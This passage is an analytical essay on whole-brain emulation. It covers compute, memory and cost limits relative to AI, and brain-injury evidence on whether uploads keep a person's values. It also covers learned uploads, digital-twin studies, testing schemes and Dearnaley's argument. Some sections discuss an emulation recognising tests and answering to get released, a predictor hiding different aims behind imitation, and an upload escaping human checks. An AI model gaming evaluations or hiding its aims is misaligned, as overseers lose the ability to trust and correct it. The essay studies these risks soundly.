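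Sandberg and Bostrom call these order-of-magnitude estimates, and their inputs for the firing-neuron model multiply to 10¹⁹, not 10¹⁸. The assumed chip speed also favors uploads. An H100 gets near 10¹⁵ operations per second only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is most of the computation a language model needs. Updating scattered synapses uses the chip's general-purpose circuits, which perform about 6.7 × 10¹³ operations per second, so the number of chips needed would rise from a thousand to about 15,000.

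More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to simulate a human brain using two models, one with very simple neurons and another that divides each neuron into five electrical compartments. They found that either would need a large cluster, but that the biggest AI machines could run it. In theory, the 100,000 chips of xAI's Colossus could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Neither model includes long-term learning.

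In 2020, Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing it would take to match what the brain can do, using any software. His central estimate was about 10¹⁵ operations per second, equivalent to a single chip in the table. The estimates of a thousand or ten million chips are higher because they are for copying the brain's machinery, not just doing its job. Programs that emulate old games consoles need a computer far more powerful than the console for the same reason.

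Simpler models might remove some of this overhead. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a model neuron by Eugene Izhikevich that needs 13 operations per simulated millisecond. The classic Hodgkin–Huxley model needs 1,200 and reproduces slightly fewer of the firing patterns in Izhikevich's comparison. But a model that imitates firing well might still leave out the chemistry behind learning. The physicist Richard Jones thinks an emulation would have to simulate molecules and is therefore infeasible, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a 2014 guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking every molecule would take 10⁴³ operations per second.

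### Why extra chips may not buy extra speed

A thousand chips could do the arithmetic for the firing-neuron model, but storing the model takes 100,000.

Memory bandwidth also limits how fast a simulation can run. An H100 reads its memory at about 3.35 terabytes per second, so one pass through all 80 gigabytes takes 24 milliseconds. A simulation that updated every synapse 1,000 times per simulated second would run about 24 times slower than real time, with most of the arithmetic circuits idle. Spreading the model over more chips would shorten each pass but cost proportionately more. Better chips help less than their peak arithmetic speed implies, because bandwidth has grown more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak arithmetic speed has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of 1.6 and bandwidth between chips by a factor of 1.4.

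Most neurons are silent at any given moment, so software can avoid many memory reads by leaving a synapse alone until a signal reaches it. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this event-driven method to cut the computing load by a few orders of magnitude. If it cut memory traffic a hundredfold, the simulation would go from 24 times slower than real time to about four times faster. The savings shrink when many neurons fire at once, and the method is hard to apply to detailed model neurons because their voltages change continuously.

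Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that event-driven simulation would be no faster in a densely connected brain. Zanichelli and colleagues disagree, mostly because they compare it with a different method. Sandberg and Bostrom's comparison method already ignored synapses that had received no signal, while Zanichelli and colleagues' updates every synapse at every step.

Delays between chips are harder to get around. A signal from one neuron to another takes about a millisecond, so when a neuron fires, its chip has about that long to signal the other chips. If the upload runs 1,000 times faster than a brain, the chip has only a microsecond, about the time a fast network takes to deliver one message between machines. At a speed-up of a million, it has a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Buying more chips doesn't shorten the delays, and can lengthen them by making the machine bigger.

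Programmers can reduce the traffic by putting closely connected neurons on the same chip and bundling signals, but adding processors still brings diminishing returns. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a simulation of 22 million neurons that sped up in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but lost 23% to overhead at 8,192.

Simulations on the scale of a human brain have so far been slow. Zanichelli and colleagues describe one by Lu and colleagues that ran 86 billion very simple neurons on about 14,000 chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. A simulation of the cerebellum, with 68 billion neurons, ran 578 times slower. Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run close to real time, partly because researchers choose models that fit their computers. Researchers couldn't do this with an upload, because it would have to reproduce a particular person's brain, which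 can't be shrunk to fit the hardware.

Hardware designed for brains could do much better. Intel's Hala Point, a machine that processes signals only when they arrive, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. About 75 of these machines would have as many neurons as the brain, but it would take about 7,800 to reach the 10¹⁵ connections that Sandberg and Bostrom assume. Hala Point's neurons may also be too simple for an upload.

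### Why Hanson expects uploads to be much faster

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects the typical upload to think about 1,000 times as fast as a person. He thinks some could run up to about a million times human speed, with hardware costs rising only in proportion to speed, because electronic circuits switch far faster than neurons and the brain's many parts work in parallel. An hour's worth of thinking would therefore cost about the same whether it was run in an hour or in a few seconds.

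The figure of 1,000 comes mainly from economics. A person takes about a tenth of a second to react. For an upload running 1,000 times faster, that becomes a ten-thousandth of a second, long enough for light to travel 15 kilometres and back. Uploads at this speed could hold natural conversations across a city, but at a million times human speed they would have to stay within 15 metres of each other to do so. Hanson also expects an economy of uploads to double every few weeks, so slower workers' jobs would change during their careers. Managers and programmers would run faster than most, because one fast mind can coordinate more tasks.

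Hanson describes mature, purpose-built hardware that might be a century away, in cities where cooling pipes take up about half the volume. The calculations above suggest that uploads on present-day AI chips would run at a few times human speed, and only if the model is simple and the software is good. Hanson also assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive, so his uploads compete with biological people and with one another. Once AI can do the same jobs, his forecast that uploads would take over most work no longer follows, even if he is right about their speed.

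### Work that speed cannot hurry

If a project needs W months of thinking and P months of waiting for the physical world, a mind running at s times human speed finishes it in W/s + P months. Suppose a biologist's project needs nine months of thought and three months for cells to grow. At 1,000 times human speed, the thinking takes between six and seven hours, but the cells still take three months to grow, so the project is only about four times as fast.

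A three-month wait would feel like 250 years to an upload running 1,000 times faster than a person, and Hanson expects minds to become too inflexible to compete after a few subjective centuries. The upload would have to slow down, pause or find something else to do. It would face similar waits whenever it needed a factory, a court ruling or an answer from a biological colleague.

AI also has to wait for cells to grow, so the biology project would take 4.8 months at five times human speed and just over three months at 500 times. An upload that was equally good at laboratory science might therefore stay fairly close to a much faster AI. In mathematics or software, which involve little waiting, the upload would fall behind by the full difference in speed.

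### What AI can do with the same hardware

AI already has most of the advantages that supporters hope uploading would give people. It can read and write much faster than a person, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model after training it once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Roughly 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026).

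If all the agents worked the whole time, they put in 880,000 hours, or about 440 working years. To match that total in the same 88 hours, a project would need 10,000 uploads at human speed or ten at 1,000 times human speed. At 1,000 chips per human-speed upload, either group would need ten million chips for computation. If each human-speed upload needed 100,000 chips to hold its memory, 10,000 of them would need a billion. An hour of an agent's work may be worth less than an hour of a first-rate mathematician's, and large teams of agents probably duplicate a lot of work. But ten human-speed uploads would have to be a thousand times as productive per hour as the agents to match their output.

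The costs are just as lopsided. The next table assumes that an H100 rents for $2 an hour and draws 700 watts, and that the world has 40 million such chips, the number forecasters working on the AI 2027 scenario gave for the end of 2026.

| Chips per upload in real time | Rent per hour | Power, before cooling | Uploads if they used every chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.7 megawatts | 40,000 |
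| 100,000 | $200,000 | 70 megawatts | 400 |
| 10 million | $20 million | 7 gigawatts | 4 |

A biological brain runs on about 20 watts. A senior professional might charge $200 an hour, a tenth of the cost of the cheapest upload in the table. Running an upload faster does little to lower the cost of an hour of thought if the number of chips has to rise in proportion, but it does help if the chips were needed only for their memory. At four times human speed on the same 100,000 chips, an hour of thought would cost $50,000.

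AI is far cheaper than an upload would be. Leading models in 2026 cost about $10–30 per million tokens, the word fragments they read and write. A 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 tokens, which cost between 3 and 9 cents. Even if the model used a hundred times as many tokens to reason about the problem, the memo would cost less than $10. An upload that spent three hours on the memo would cost at least $6,000. The thousand chips running that upload could instead run perhaps 60 to 125 copies of a large AI model, each handling many requests at once.

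Cheaper chips would not close this gap, because AI would run on them too. To narrow it, uploads would need savings that apply only to them, such as simpler neuron models or chips designed for brain emulation. Competition from AI would also limit what uploads could earn, since employers would have little reason to pay an upload more than the price of having AI do the same job.

### Whether AI has a higher ceiling

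Running an upload faster or copying it does not necessarily make it think better. If a person lacks the idea that would solve a problem, a thousand copies of them may all fail in the same way, and one copy running a thousand times faster may only fail sooner.

In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eth wants uploads to come before de novo AI but accepts that AI would probably end up more capable. De novo AI doesn't have to keep the brain's architecture as an emulation does, so Eth expects it to have a higher upper limit on ability and to improve faster on the way to it.

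Engineers can enlarge an AI model's memory, change its structure, train it on different material and discard it if the result is poor. They can repeat this many times and keep only what helps. A human brain has to control breathing, balance and digestion as well as think, and evolution had to build it from cells and keep it small enough to fit through a birth canal. A faithful emulation inherits these functions and limits. Engineers might still remove some of them or add new cortex, but such changes weaken the argument from inheritance, just as patches for missing learning rules do.

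Eth says AI's upper limit is "presumably" higher than that of uploads, but nobody has measured how far an emulated brain could go. Human brains vary a lot in ability despite having broadly the same architecture, so uploads may have room to improve. Hanson allows for perhaps a thousand useful tweaks to uploaded minds, but he expects no useful reorganisation while brains remain poorly understood. Eth counts the slower improvement of uploads as a safety advantage, because people would have more time to stop one that went wrong. That is a reasonable point about safety, but slower improvement would also leave uploads behind AI, and an upload that people can easily outpace and stop would struggle to stop a dangerous AI.

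### How uploads might make up the difference

Uploads could use AI tools to keep pace with AI, but so could biological people. If AI did nearly all the work, an upload would contribute mainly by choosing goals and checking results, which might still be valuable. Suppose an AI team finishes its part of a project in a day and then waits nine days for a person to review it. An upload that reviewed the work at nine times human speed would cut the project from ten days to two, while doubling the AI's speed would save only half a day.

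Eth applies similar reasoning to AI training. Some proposals for teaching human values to AI rely on people's feedback, and fast uploads could give more of it in the time available. In another proposal, a human brain would supply the wishes and an AI would carry them out. Eth thinks AI would be easier to connect to a virtual brain than to a biological one, and that a fast upload might keep the human half from slowing the system down. Both ideas need uploads whose judgment is good enough to justify the expense. The uploads must also understand the work they review, because reading a proof nine times faster than the original person doesn't help if they can't follow it.

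The second reply is that uploads could be edited. The full access to the mind that Koene describes would let an upload try small improvements and undo the bad ones, which no biological person can do. A better memory or less need for sleep might bring useful gains without much understanding of the whole brain. But to keep pace with AI that improves every few months, the edits would have to be frequent and large, and Koene's own warning about modifications applies most strongly to such edits.

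Uploads might also link their minds. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes linking brains in much the same way that 200–250 million nerve fibres link the two halves of one brain. An economist who merged with a physicist might notice a connection between their fields that neither would have thought to ask about. Merged minds could also learn from each other without lessons, and each could confirm that the other was committed to a shared goal.

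Sotala and Valpola's main evidence comes from patients who seem to have two separate minds after surgeons cut the fibres between the two halves of their brains. They infer that joining two brains might produce one mind. But this mind would probably have only one stream of attention, so it might know more than either person did without being able to think about more at once. To keep several streams, they suggest an exocortex, an artificial extension of the brain that could pool several people's memories. They assume that the whole cortex processes information in roughly the same way, and cite experiments in which the hearing area of young animals came to represent sights after surgeons rerouted the nerves.

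Researchers who have described linking uploaded minds acknowledge that the idea is speculative and that they have passed over many details. Software would make it easy to add 200 million connections between two uploads, but someone would still have to know where to attach them. Two copies of the same person might be the easiest to link, since their memories would mostly have the same form, but they would also have the least to teach each other. Copies of an AI model already share everything they learned in training, and developers can combine lessons from many copies into a single update. Linking would bring uploads closer to matching this advantage.

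### When uploads could keep pace

Uploads may not have to keep up with AI for long. If they are meant to oversee one dangerous stage of AI development, or to help design safer systems, they need to be useful only until that stage is over. Governments might also limit how capable AI can become or how many chips it can use. In both cases, uploads would face a lower standard than in open competition, and would only have to be worth building for a particular job.

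Suppose governments hold AI near human ability for a year and fund 100 uploads, each running at four times human speed on 100,000 chips. The group would use ten million chips, a quarter of the assumed world total, and cost about $175 billion. The same money would pay more than 400,000 biological researchers at $200 an hour. Choosing the uploads makes sense only if the work has to happen in sequence, so that more researchers can't speed it up, or if the uploads have abilities that nobody else can supply. If each upload needed only 1,000 chips to run at the same speed, the cost would fall to $1.75 billion, which a government could justify much more easily.

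Without limits on AI, uploads would keep pace only if several demanding assumptions held. A simple model of the brain would have to be enough, even to capture how it learns, and hardware made for emulation would have to overcome the memory and communication limits. In addition, either AI would have to stop improving near human level for some technical reason, or uploads would have to accept edits far beyond what neuroscientists now know how to make. If AI keeps improving and buyers are free to choose, they will get more thinking for their money from AI, and uploads will find work mainly where someone wants a human being, or a particular person, to do it.

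## Checking how much of a person's values an emulation would preserve

Anyone who pays extra for an upload presumably wants a particular person's judgment and character, but an emulation might do useful work well before it reproduced either. A company can test in an afternoon whether an emulation writes good software, and can keep adjusting the model until it does. Testing whether the emulation would keep a promise that no longer served its interests takes much longer, and the company earns less from getting it right.

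Reproducing a person's skills may also take less biological detail than reproducing their conscience, attachments or restraint. Solving an equation takes minutes and draws mainly on existing knowledge, while caring for a friend over many years involves memory, emotion and the body, which depend on slower chemistry that a scan could easily miss. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in The Conversation that a good enough emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. He thought a cruder kind would probably come first, and that it would yield "a distorted human-ish mind".

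### What an emulation could be missing

If a project can't measure the receptor proteins at each synapse, it will have to fill in typical values for each type of cell. The upload would keep the person's wiring, but its temperament might move towards the average.

Drugs give a rough idea of what wrong receptor settings could do to an upload, because they change the brain's chemical signals without changing most of its wiring. Benzodiazepines, which doctors prescribe for anxiety, impair the formation of memories, and some antidepressants change how people process emotion. People who take these drugs are still recognisably themselves, which is somewhat reassuring. But an upload with dozens of slightly wrong receptor settings would be like someone taking an untested combination of dozens of drugs.

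Eth is more optimistic, arguing that minor mistakes may be tolerable because the brain is resilient to small disturbances. This is a good argument about scattered damage, but it is weaker for a wrong receptor setting, which affects every synapse of that type in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out.

An emulation might also be unable to learn. In 1953, a surgeon trying to cure Henry Molaison's epilepsy removed most of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain. Molaison, known to researchers as H.M., could still hold a conversation and scored above average on intelligence tests, but he forgot new people and events within minutes. He could learn physical skills, such as tracing a shape seen in a mirror, but didn't remember practising them.

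An upload whose synapses never changed would keep the attachments its original had on the day of the scan, but it couldn't form new ones. It would also forget promises it made after the scan, so it couldn't reliably keep them, however honest the original was.

The brain also responds to hunger, tiredness, heartbeat and hormones such as cortisol. An emulation with no simulated body would receive none of these signals, and one with a crude body would receive the wrong ones. Some of them may not matter much, since people paralysed from the neck down lose much of the feeling from their bodies but keep their consciences. However, their blood still carries hormones to the brain, and an emulation would lack those hormone signals unless someone modelled them.

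Small errors could also grow as the emulation runs. Mineault and colleagues warn that a replica may behave in unintended ways if its physical details are wrong or it receives different inputs, and they note that identical twins can lead very different lives. Some of this divergence is harmless, because the original person's life could also have gone several ways.

An error in a learning rule is more worrying. If the model strengthened synapses slightly too much after each reward, people might not notice for an hour or a day, but each day's experience would push the upload a little further in the same direction.

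### What brain injuries do to values and intelligence

Some brain injuries change how people treat others and run their lives while leaving their intelligence largely intact. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man known as EVR, who had lost part of the lower front of his brain when surgeons removed a tumour. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt in a reckless business venture, lost several jobs and divorced twice.

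The most famous case dates from 1848, when an explosion drove an iron rod through the front of Phineas Gage's head. People who knew him reported that a responsible railway foreman had become rude and unreliable. The review *The neurobiology of moral sense* treats this as the first clear demonstration that moral judgment depends on particular brain systems. However, the surviving records of Gage's behaviour are sparse, and he later worked for years as a stagecoach driver in Chile.

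Later researchers have concentrated on the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region in the lower middle of the front of the brain. *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation* (2024) reports an experiment in which 25 patients with vmPFC damage chose repeatedly between resting and making a physical effort to earn a reward, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for another person. The researchers compared them with 15 patients who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 40 healthy people. The vmPFC patients used less force than either comparison group when the reward was for someone else.

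Damage near the middle of the region made patients less willing to help others, but damage towards the side made them more helpful than patients with injuries elsewhere. So even if a project knew roughly how much of this region it had got wrong, it couldn't tell whether the upload would be kinder or more selfish than the original.

Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018) tested a more emotional situation in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*. They aroused participants' empathy, measured what the participants then did, and concluded that people need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex to help someone in distress.

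Brain injuries also change how people judge moral dilemmas. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, a review of patient studies, reports that people with vmPFC damage usually respond normally to questions about issues like tax fraud. But when the choice is whether to kill someone with their own hands to save several others, they agree more often, decide faster, and show less of the sweating that accompanies emotion. They also tend to judge actions by their results and neglect intentions, so they respond unusually to a failed attempt to hurt someone.

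*Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists studies that found the same shift towards sacrificing one person in people with frontal head injuries and in people with a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes. Damage to the hippocampus has the opposite effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that patients with damage on both sides approved of harming one person to save others significantly less often than healthy people did, and showed more emotional arousal while deciding. An upload with a faulty memory system might therefore make different moral choices as well as forget things.

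This doesn't prove that the patients' values got worse, since many philosophers think it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. The dilemmas are also imaginary, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* warns that they don't reveal what anyone would actually do. When vmPFC patients played a game for real money, they rejected unfair offers more often than other people, even at a cost to themselves. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that they have simply become cold and calculating.

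The safest inference is that an emulation can keep a person's knowledge and reasoning but lose some of what made that person trustworthy. The loss might show up at work, since EVR could pass intelligence tests but couldn't keep a job. A company would then have a commercial reason to fix the problem. But it would probably stop once the upload was punctual and finished its projects, which falls far short of restoring the original person's conscience.

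*The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that damage to the same part of the brain before the age of 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour that persists despite repeated attempts to correct it. An upload might fare better because it would begin with an adult's memories. But if the faulty part also helps people learn from their mistakes, the upload might have trouble learning to behave better.

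### Why filling gaps with machine learning weakens the argument

Projects that can't recover a mechanism from brain tissue may train an artificial network to replace it. Modellers did something similar for two prominent 2024 models of parts of the fly's brain, using training on a task or on behaviour to find some settings that nobody had measured directly.

An upload is supposed to inherit human values by running the processes that produced them, so each artificial part weakens the case for expecting it to have those values. Critics of emulation research add that training will favour useful parts over faithful ones, because engineers can easily tell whether a network makes the emulation more useful but can't easily tell whether it makes the emulation more like the original person. The critics imagine an emulation that is just like a person for 30 seconds and then gradually becomes alien,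 because it learns from experience by rules that no human brain uses.

How much an artificial network affects an upload's values depends on which part of the brain it replaces and how engineers train it. A network that processes colour could work quite differently from a human brain without changing the person's moral values. A network trained to match recordings of real neurons could more reasonably be called human than one trained to complete tasks, though it might still go wrong in conditions that the recordings didn't cover. Artificial parts would probably be riskiest in the systems for reward and long-term learning, because these shape what the upload will want later. Neuroscientists also find these systems the hardest to measure, so a project would be most tempted to use artificial parts there.

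### Eth's J-shaped curve

Eth thinks a half-finished copy of a brain would be less safe than an AI with nothing in common with the brain, even if faithful copies are safe because they contain human values. His graph of expected safety against similarity to a human brain is J-shaped, falling at first and then rising steeply.

The shape comes from adding two effects. As an AI becomes more brain-like, it becomes messier, which makes it harder to give it whatever values its makers choose. It also gains human values of its own, such as compassion, but Eth expects most of that gain to come only when the AI is very similar to a brain.

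Let x be an AI's similarity to a brain, from 0 for an AI that borrows nothing from the brain to 1 for a faithful emulation. Suppose messiness reduces safety by x units and inherited values increase it by 2x⁴. The net change in safety is then 2x⁴ − x.

- Halfway to a faithful emulation, the net change is −0.375, so the system is less safe than an AI that borrows nothing.
- At x = 0.79 the two effects cancel out.
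- At x = 1 the emulation is one unit safer.

If inherited values added 2x instead, the net change would be x and there would be no dip at all.

Eth gives no measurements for either effect, so the dip depends on the assumption that human values appear late. Brain injuries only partly support this assumption. A mostly intact brain can lose some of its concern for others, but most people with brain injuries are not dangerous, and some of the patients in the 2024 experiment became more helpful. Eth also thinks the brain tolerates small mistakes, which suggests that the right-hand end of the curve is fairly flat and that a project would have more room for error.

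De novo AI, at the left-hand end of Eth's curve, has changed since he drew it in 2017. He thought it would be extremely hard to specify values such as fairness in a way that a de novo AI could understand. Language models learn a lot about fairness from human writing, which makes this end safer than he expected, although a model can understand a value without acting on it. Language models are also very messy, so de novo AI has lost some of its supposed advantage in tidiness.

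A single scale of similarity also doesn't show which parts of the brain a system has. A system that borrowed selectively from the brain, as Mineault and colleagues recommend, might well be safer than one that borrowed nothing. But a system that copied the brain's ability to learn and plan, and left out everything that makes people care about each other, could be just as similar to a brain overall and much more dangerous. Eth's curve is a reasonable warning about systems like that, but it doesn't show how close to a faithful copy a project needs to get.

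### Learning a person instead of scanning one

A learned upload would avoid the scan altogether. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Cole Wyeth proposes to train a network to act as a particular person would, using recordings of the person's brain and body as well as their behaviour. The training would go roughly like this:

1. Record what the person does in many situations, along with activity in their brain and other signals from their body.
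2. Train a new network to predict each action from the situation and the recordings.
3. Gradually replace the recordings with older ones, taken longer before each action.

The third step is included because a recent recording may contain a decision the brain has already made. A network could read off that decision without learning anything about how the person reached it. With older recordings, the network has to reproduce more of the thinking itself.

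Wyeth insists on starting with an untrained network. An adapted large language model might from the start be much more capable than the person it imitates, and dangerous if the imitation went wrong. He also wants a carefully controlled training environment, so that the network learns to predict the person without also having to predict the rest of the world.

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky raises the main objection, that predicting a person is a different and harder task than being one. Anyone can make up a string of nonsense words, but an observer would have to know an enormous amount about the speaker's mind to give the right word a 20% chance before hearing it. Similarly, it is easy to multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the primes, but very hard to predict the primes from the product alone.

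A model can predict someone's mistakes without making them itself. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress playing a character less clever than she is. If training produces something like the actress, a learned upload may behave exactly like the person while it plays the part, but its own aims, if it has any, could be completely different.

Wyeth accepts the argument but thinks the problem can be avoided. Prediction is harder than imitation only when the person might do any of several things, because the predictor has to work out how likely each one is. If the recordings leave almost no doubt about what the person will do next, predicting the action is no harder than producing it. The simplest network that predicts well might then work like the person's brain, and training would not favour one that works like an actress playing the person.

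That works only if the recordings are very good, and nobody can record a whole human brain neuron by neuron. The third step of the training also brings back the uncertainty that the recordings were supposed to remove. If the recordings are fresh, the network can read the answer off them. If they are very old, it might have to play the person as an actress plays a role. Recordings of some age in between may avoid both problems, but nobody has shown this.

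Replying to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano agreed that language models are best seen as predictors and will probably think in very unhuman ways. But he pointed out that the training goal alone doesn't determine how a model does its most useful thinking. Wyeth's hope is therefore still possible, but Christiano's point gives little reason to share it. A project would have to look inside the network to find out which kind of mind it had made.

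Wyeth thinks the remaining problem is the ordinary machine learning problem of getting a network to behave correctly in situations unlike its training. A reader replied that researchers have struggled with this for years. The problem is especially serious for an upload with unusual power, because the recordings would come from a person who had never had such power. Wyeth also expects an emulation to drift from its original over time unless someone prevents it.

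### How well models imitate particular people

Nobody has tried Wyeth's method. Researchers have tried the easier task of giving a language model information about a person and asking it to respond as that person would. They often call the result a digital twin. Wyeth doubts that prompting a language model this way would produce an emulation that behaves correctly in new situations, so these experiments are a poor test of his plan, but they do show where imitation tends to fail.

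*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng et al., 2025) compared people with digital twins built from more than 500 answers that each person had given about themselves. Across 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, the correlation between a twin's responses and the person's own was only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of that size accounts for about 4% of the differences between people. Twins built from all the personal data did only slightly better than twins built only from facts such as age and sex.

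Twins can look more accurate than this because most people are fairly close to average. A model that predicts that everyone is moderately conscientious will be nearly right most of the time, even with no information about the individual. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a low average error is therefore no evidence that a model has captured an individual. In many of its tests, the models' predictions for individuals stayed close to their predictions for people in general. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. This is a serious weakness for uploading, because a sensible project would choose someone unusually trustworthy, and a model that drifts towards the average would lose that trustworthiness.

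In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), richer profiles improved what the twins' writing conveyed but not how well it matched the person's individual style. The twins also varied less than real people do. *TwinVoice* (2025) describes a test called BehaviorChain, in which models repeatedly predict a person's next action and do worse as the chain gets longer.

In the most lifelike experiment, reported in *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model imitate Wellyanto in conversation. They gave it access to 434,085 messages from about ten years of his conversations, 39% of which he had sent, along with a personality test, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Twenty friends and colleagues who had known him for between two and 13 years then took part in ten-minute text chats without knowing that an AI was involved.

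In each of ten rounds, one friend chatted with the AI and with another friend pretending to be Wellyanto, then had to choose which one was Wellyanto. They chose the AI seven times. In another 20 rounds, friends chose between the AI and Wellyanto himself, and picked him 13 times. With so few rounds, neither result is distinguishable from guessing.

The friends' explanations are more informative than the scores. Several thought the AI exaggerated Wellyanto's style, with too many emojis and the same repeated greeting. One had called it incompetent and was suspicious when it didn't object, because Wellyanto "would've pushed back". Another recognised the real Wellyanto because he mentioned New Orleans, where they had been at a bachelor party together. The AI saw the same exchange but didn't join in. So it had learned his writing style much better than when he would stand up for himself or what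 he shared with his friends.

Some of these faults may be easy to fix. The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, an old model by late 2026, and instructed it to stay on topic, which may have made it less likely to argue. They also mention an earlier experiment, the Individual Turing Test, in which models did far better at fooling strangers than acquaintances. Better models will no doubt fool more friends, but they could still be imitating a person without sharing that person's values.

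### Testing an emulation before trusting it

A chat with friends is a weak test of fidelity even when no AI is involved. Wellyanto and colleagues also ran 30 rounds in which one person impersonated another in a group of people who knew each other well. The judges identified the real person 17 times, again no better than guessing.

A stricter test would have to begin before the scan, because the scan destroys the brain and leaves nobody to compare the upload with. The person could write down memories they had never told anyone, and the project could seal the account until the upload was running. If the upload remembered them, it could not have learned them from a diary or message archive. This would be good evidence about memory but weak evidence about values, since EVR had kept his memories too.

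To test values, the project could give the original and the upload the same several hundred choices, then retest the original a month later, because people don't always give the same answer twice. If the original agreed with their earlier answers 80% of the time and the upload agreed with them 78% of the time, the upload would have matched those answers about as well as the original did. The choices should have real consequences wherever possible, such as giving up money or making an effort for a stranger, because people may answer imaginary dilemmas one way and act another.

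In one respect, uploads would be easier to test than people, because a project could save a copy, put it through the same situation a thousand times, and see how often it lied or gave in to a threat. Eth argues that psychologists and psychiatrists could also screen uploads for antisocial tendencies, which they can't easily do for an AI with an unfamiliar kind of mind. Their methods would be useful, but are designed for people with ordinary brains, and an emulation could have faults that no patient has ever had. It could also recognise the tests and give the answers that would get it released.

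Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine what a long programme of testing might be like for the emulation being tested. In their example, a company makes an emulation called Emma by averaging scans of thousands of volunteers. At first she is too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, her mind resembles that of someone dreaming or going through psychosis, and she probably has experiences. She can think clearly only after about another million years of trial and error.

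The company then tests her values by making her believe she has escaped and giving her apparent chances to copy herself or kill her enemies. It also puts her through bereavement, betrayal and social exclusion. Whenever she makes a bad choice, the company erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tries again.

Emma is a thought experiment, and Bradley and Saad say that they aren't predicting how a typical emulation would be treated. No real project could carry out that much trial and error soon. If every AI chip in the world ran emulations at four times human speed, and each emulation needed 100,000 chips, a million years of experience would take about 600 years. But even a few hundred failed attempts could create as many confused or terrified minds, and a project that wanted to avoid this would have to test less.

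Once the company adjusts Emma's brain until she passes its tests, her good behaviour is no longer evidence that the scans preserved anyone's values, because the company has trained that behaviour into her. A project that wanted such evidence would have to keep some tests aside and never use them to adjust the model.

A short test, however careful, is a poor guide to how an upload's values will change over a long life. Suppose ordinary experience randomly raises or lowers a trait such as patience by one unit a day. Many of these changes cancel out, so the typical net change after n days is about √n units. Suppose a faulty learning rule also reduces the upload's patience by a tenth of a unit every day. After n days this loss is n/10 units, which is smaller than the typical random change for the first 100 days and larger after that.

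| Time running | Typical random change | Change from the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 2.6 units | 0.7 units |
| 100 days | 10 units | 10 units |
| 400 days | 20 units | 40 units |
| 10 years | 60 units | 365 units |

After a week, nobody could distinguish a slow-acting fault in the emulation from ordinary fluctuations, but after ten years it would have transformed the upload. Running the upload at four times human speed would cut a ten-year test to two and a half years, which is still too long if the upload is supposed to help in an emergency.

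A project could find the fault sooner by running many copies and averaging their changes. With 100 copies, the random part of the average would shrink tenfold, and the fault would stand out after about four days. But the project would still have to decide whether the change was a fault, because real people also change in consistent directions as they age, and nobody would know how this person would have changed.

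Long-running surveys that question the same people year after year may be the best available comparison for uploads. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) points out that these surveys record how each person's values and behaviour change. A project could check whether its uploads changed about as much as surveyed people of the same age and background. That would expose an upload that was changing far too quickly, but an upload that became crueller could still pass, because some people do too as they get older.

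## Judging whether a faithful copy would be aligned with other people

Suppose a project solved all of these problems and made a perfect copy of a decent person. People who knew the original had good reasons to trust them, such as decades of kept promises and honest accounts. But the original built that record among neighbours, employers and police officers who could have punished dishonesty. The copy would have the same memories and motives, but it might not face the same restraints.

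### Dearnaley's argument

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley argues that no human upload would be aligned, not even an upload of the best person alive. His case comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humans have self-interested aims, and nearly all of them care more about themselves and their families than about strangers.
2. They treat strangers decently partly because other people can catch and punish them if they don't.
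3. A faithful upload has the same aims as its original.
4. An upload with superhuman abilities could escape the checks that restrained its original.
5. Uploads are therefore not aligned by default.

A perfectly faithful upload would keep its original's aims, but the other premises are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes that people favour themselves, though to very different degrees. Economists and psychologists have tested how much good behaviour depends on the risk of punishment. We can only forecast whether uploads could escape that risk, which depends on who owns the computers they run on and how capable everyone else is by then.

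Dearnaley's standard for alignment is complete selflessness, and he thinks even excellent parents fall short of it. He accepts that all but a few percent of people have a working conscience and a sense of fairness, so they would be less dangerous than an AI that cared only about making paperclips.

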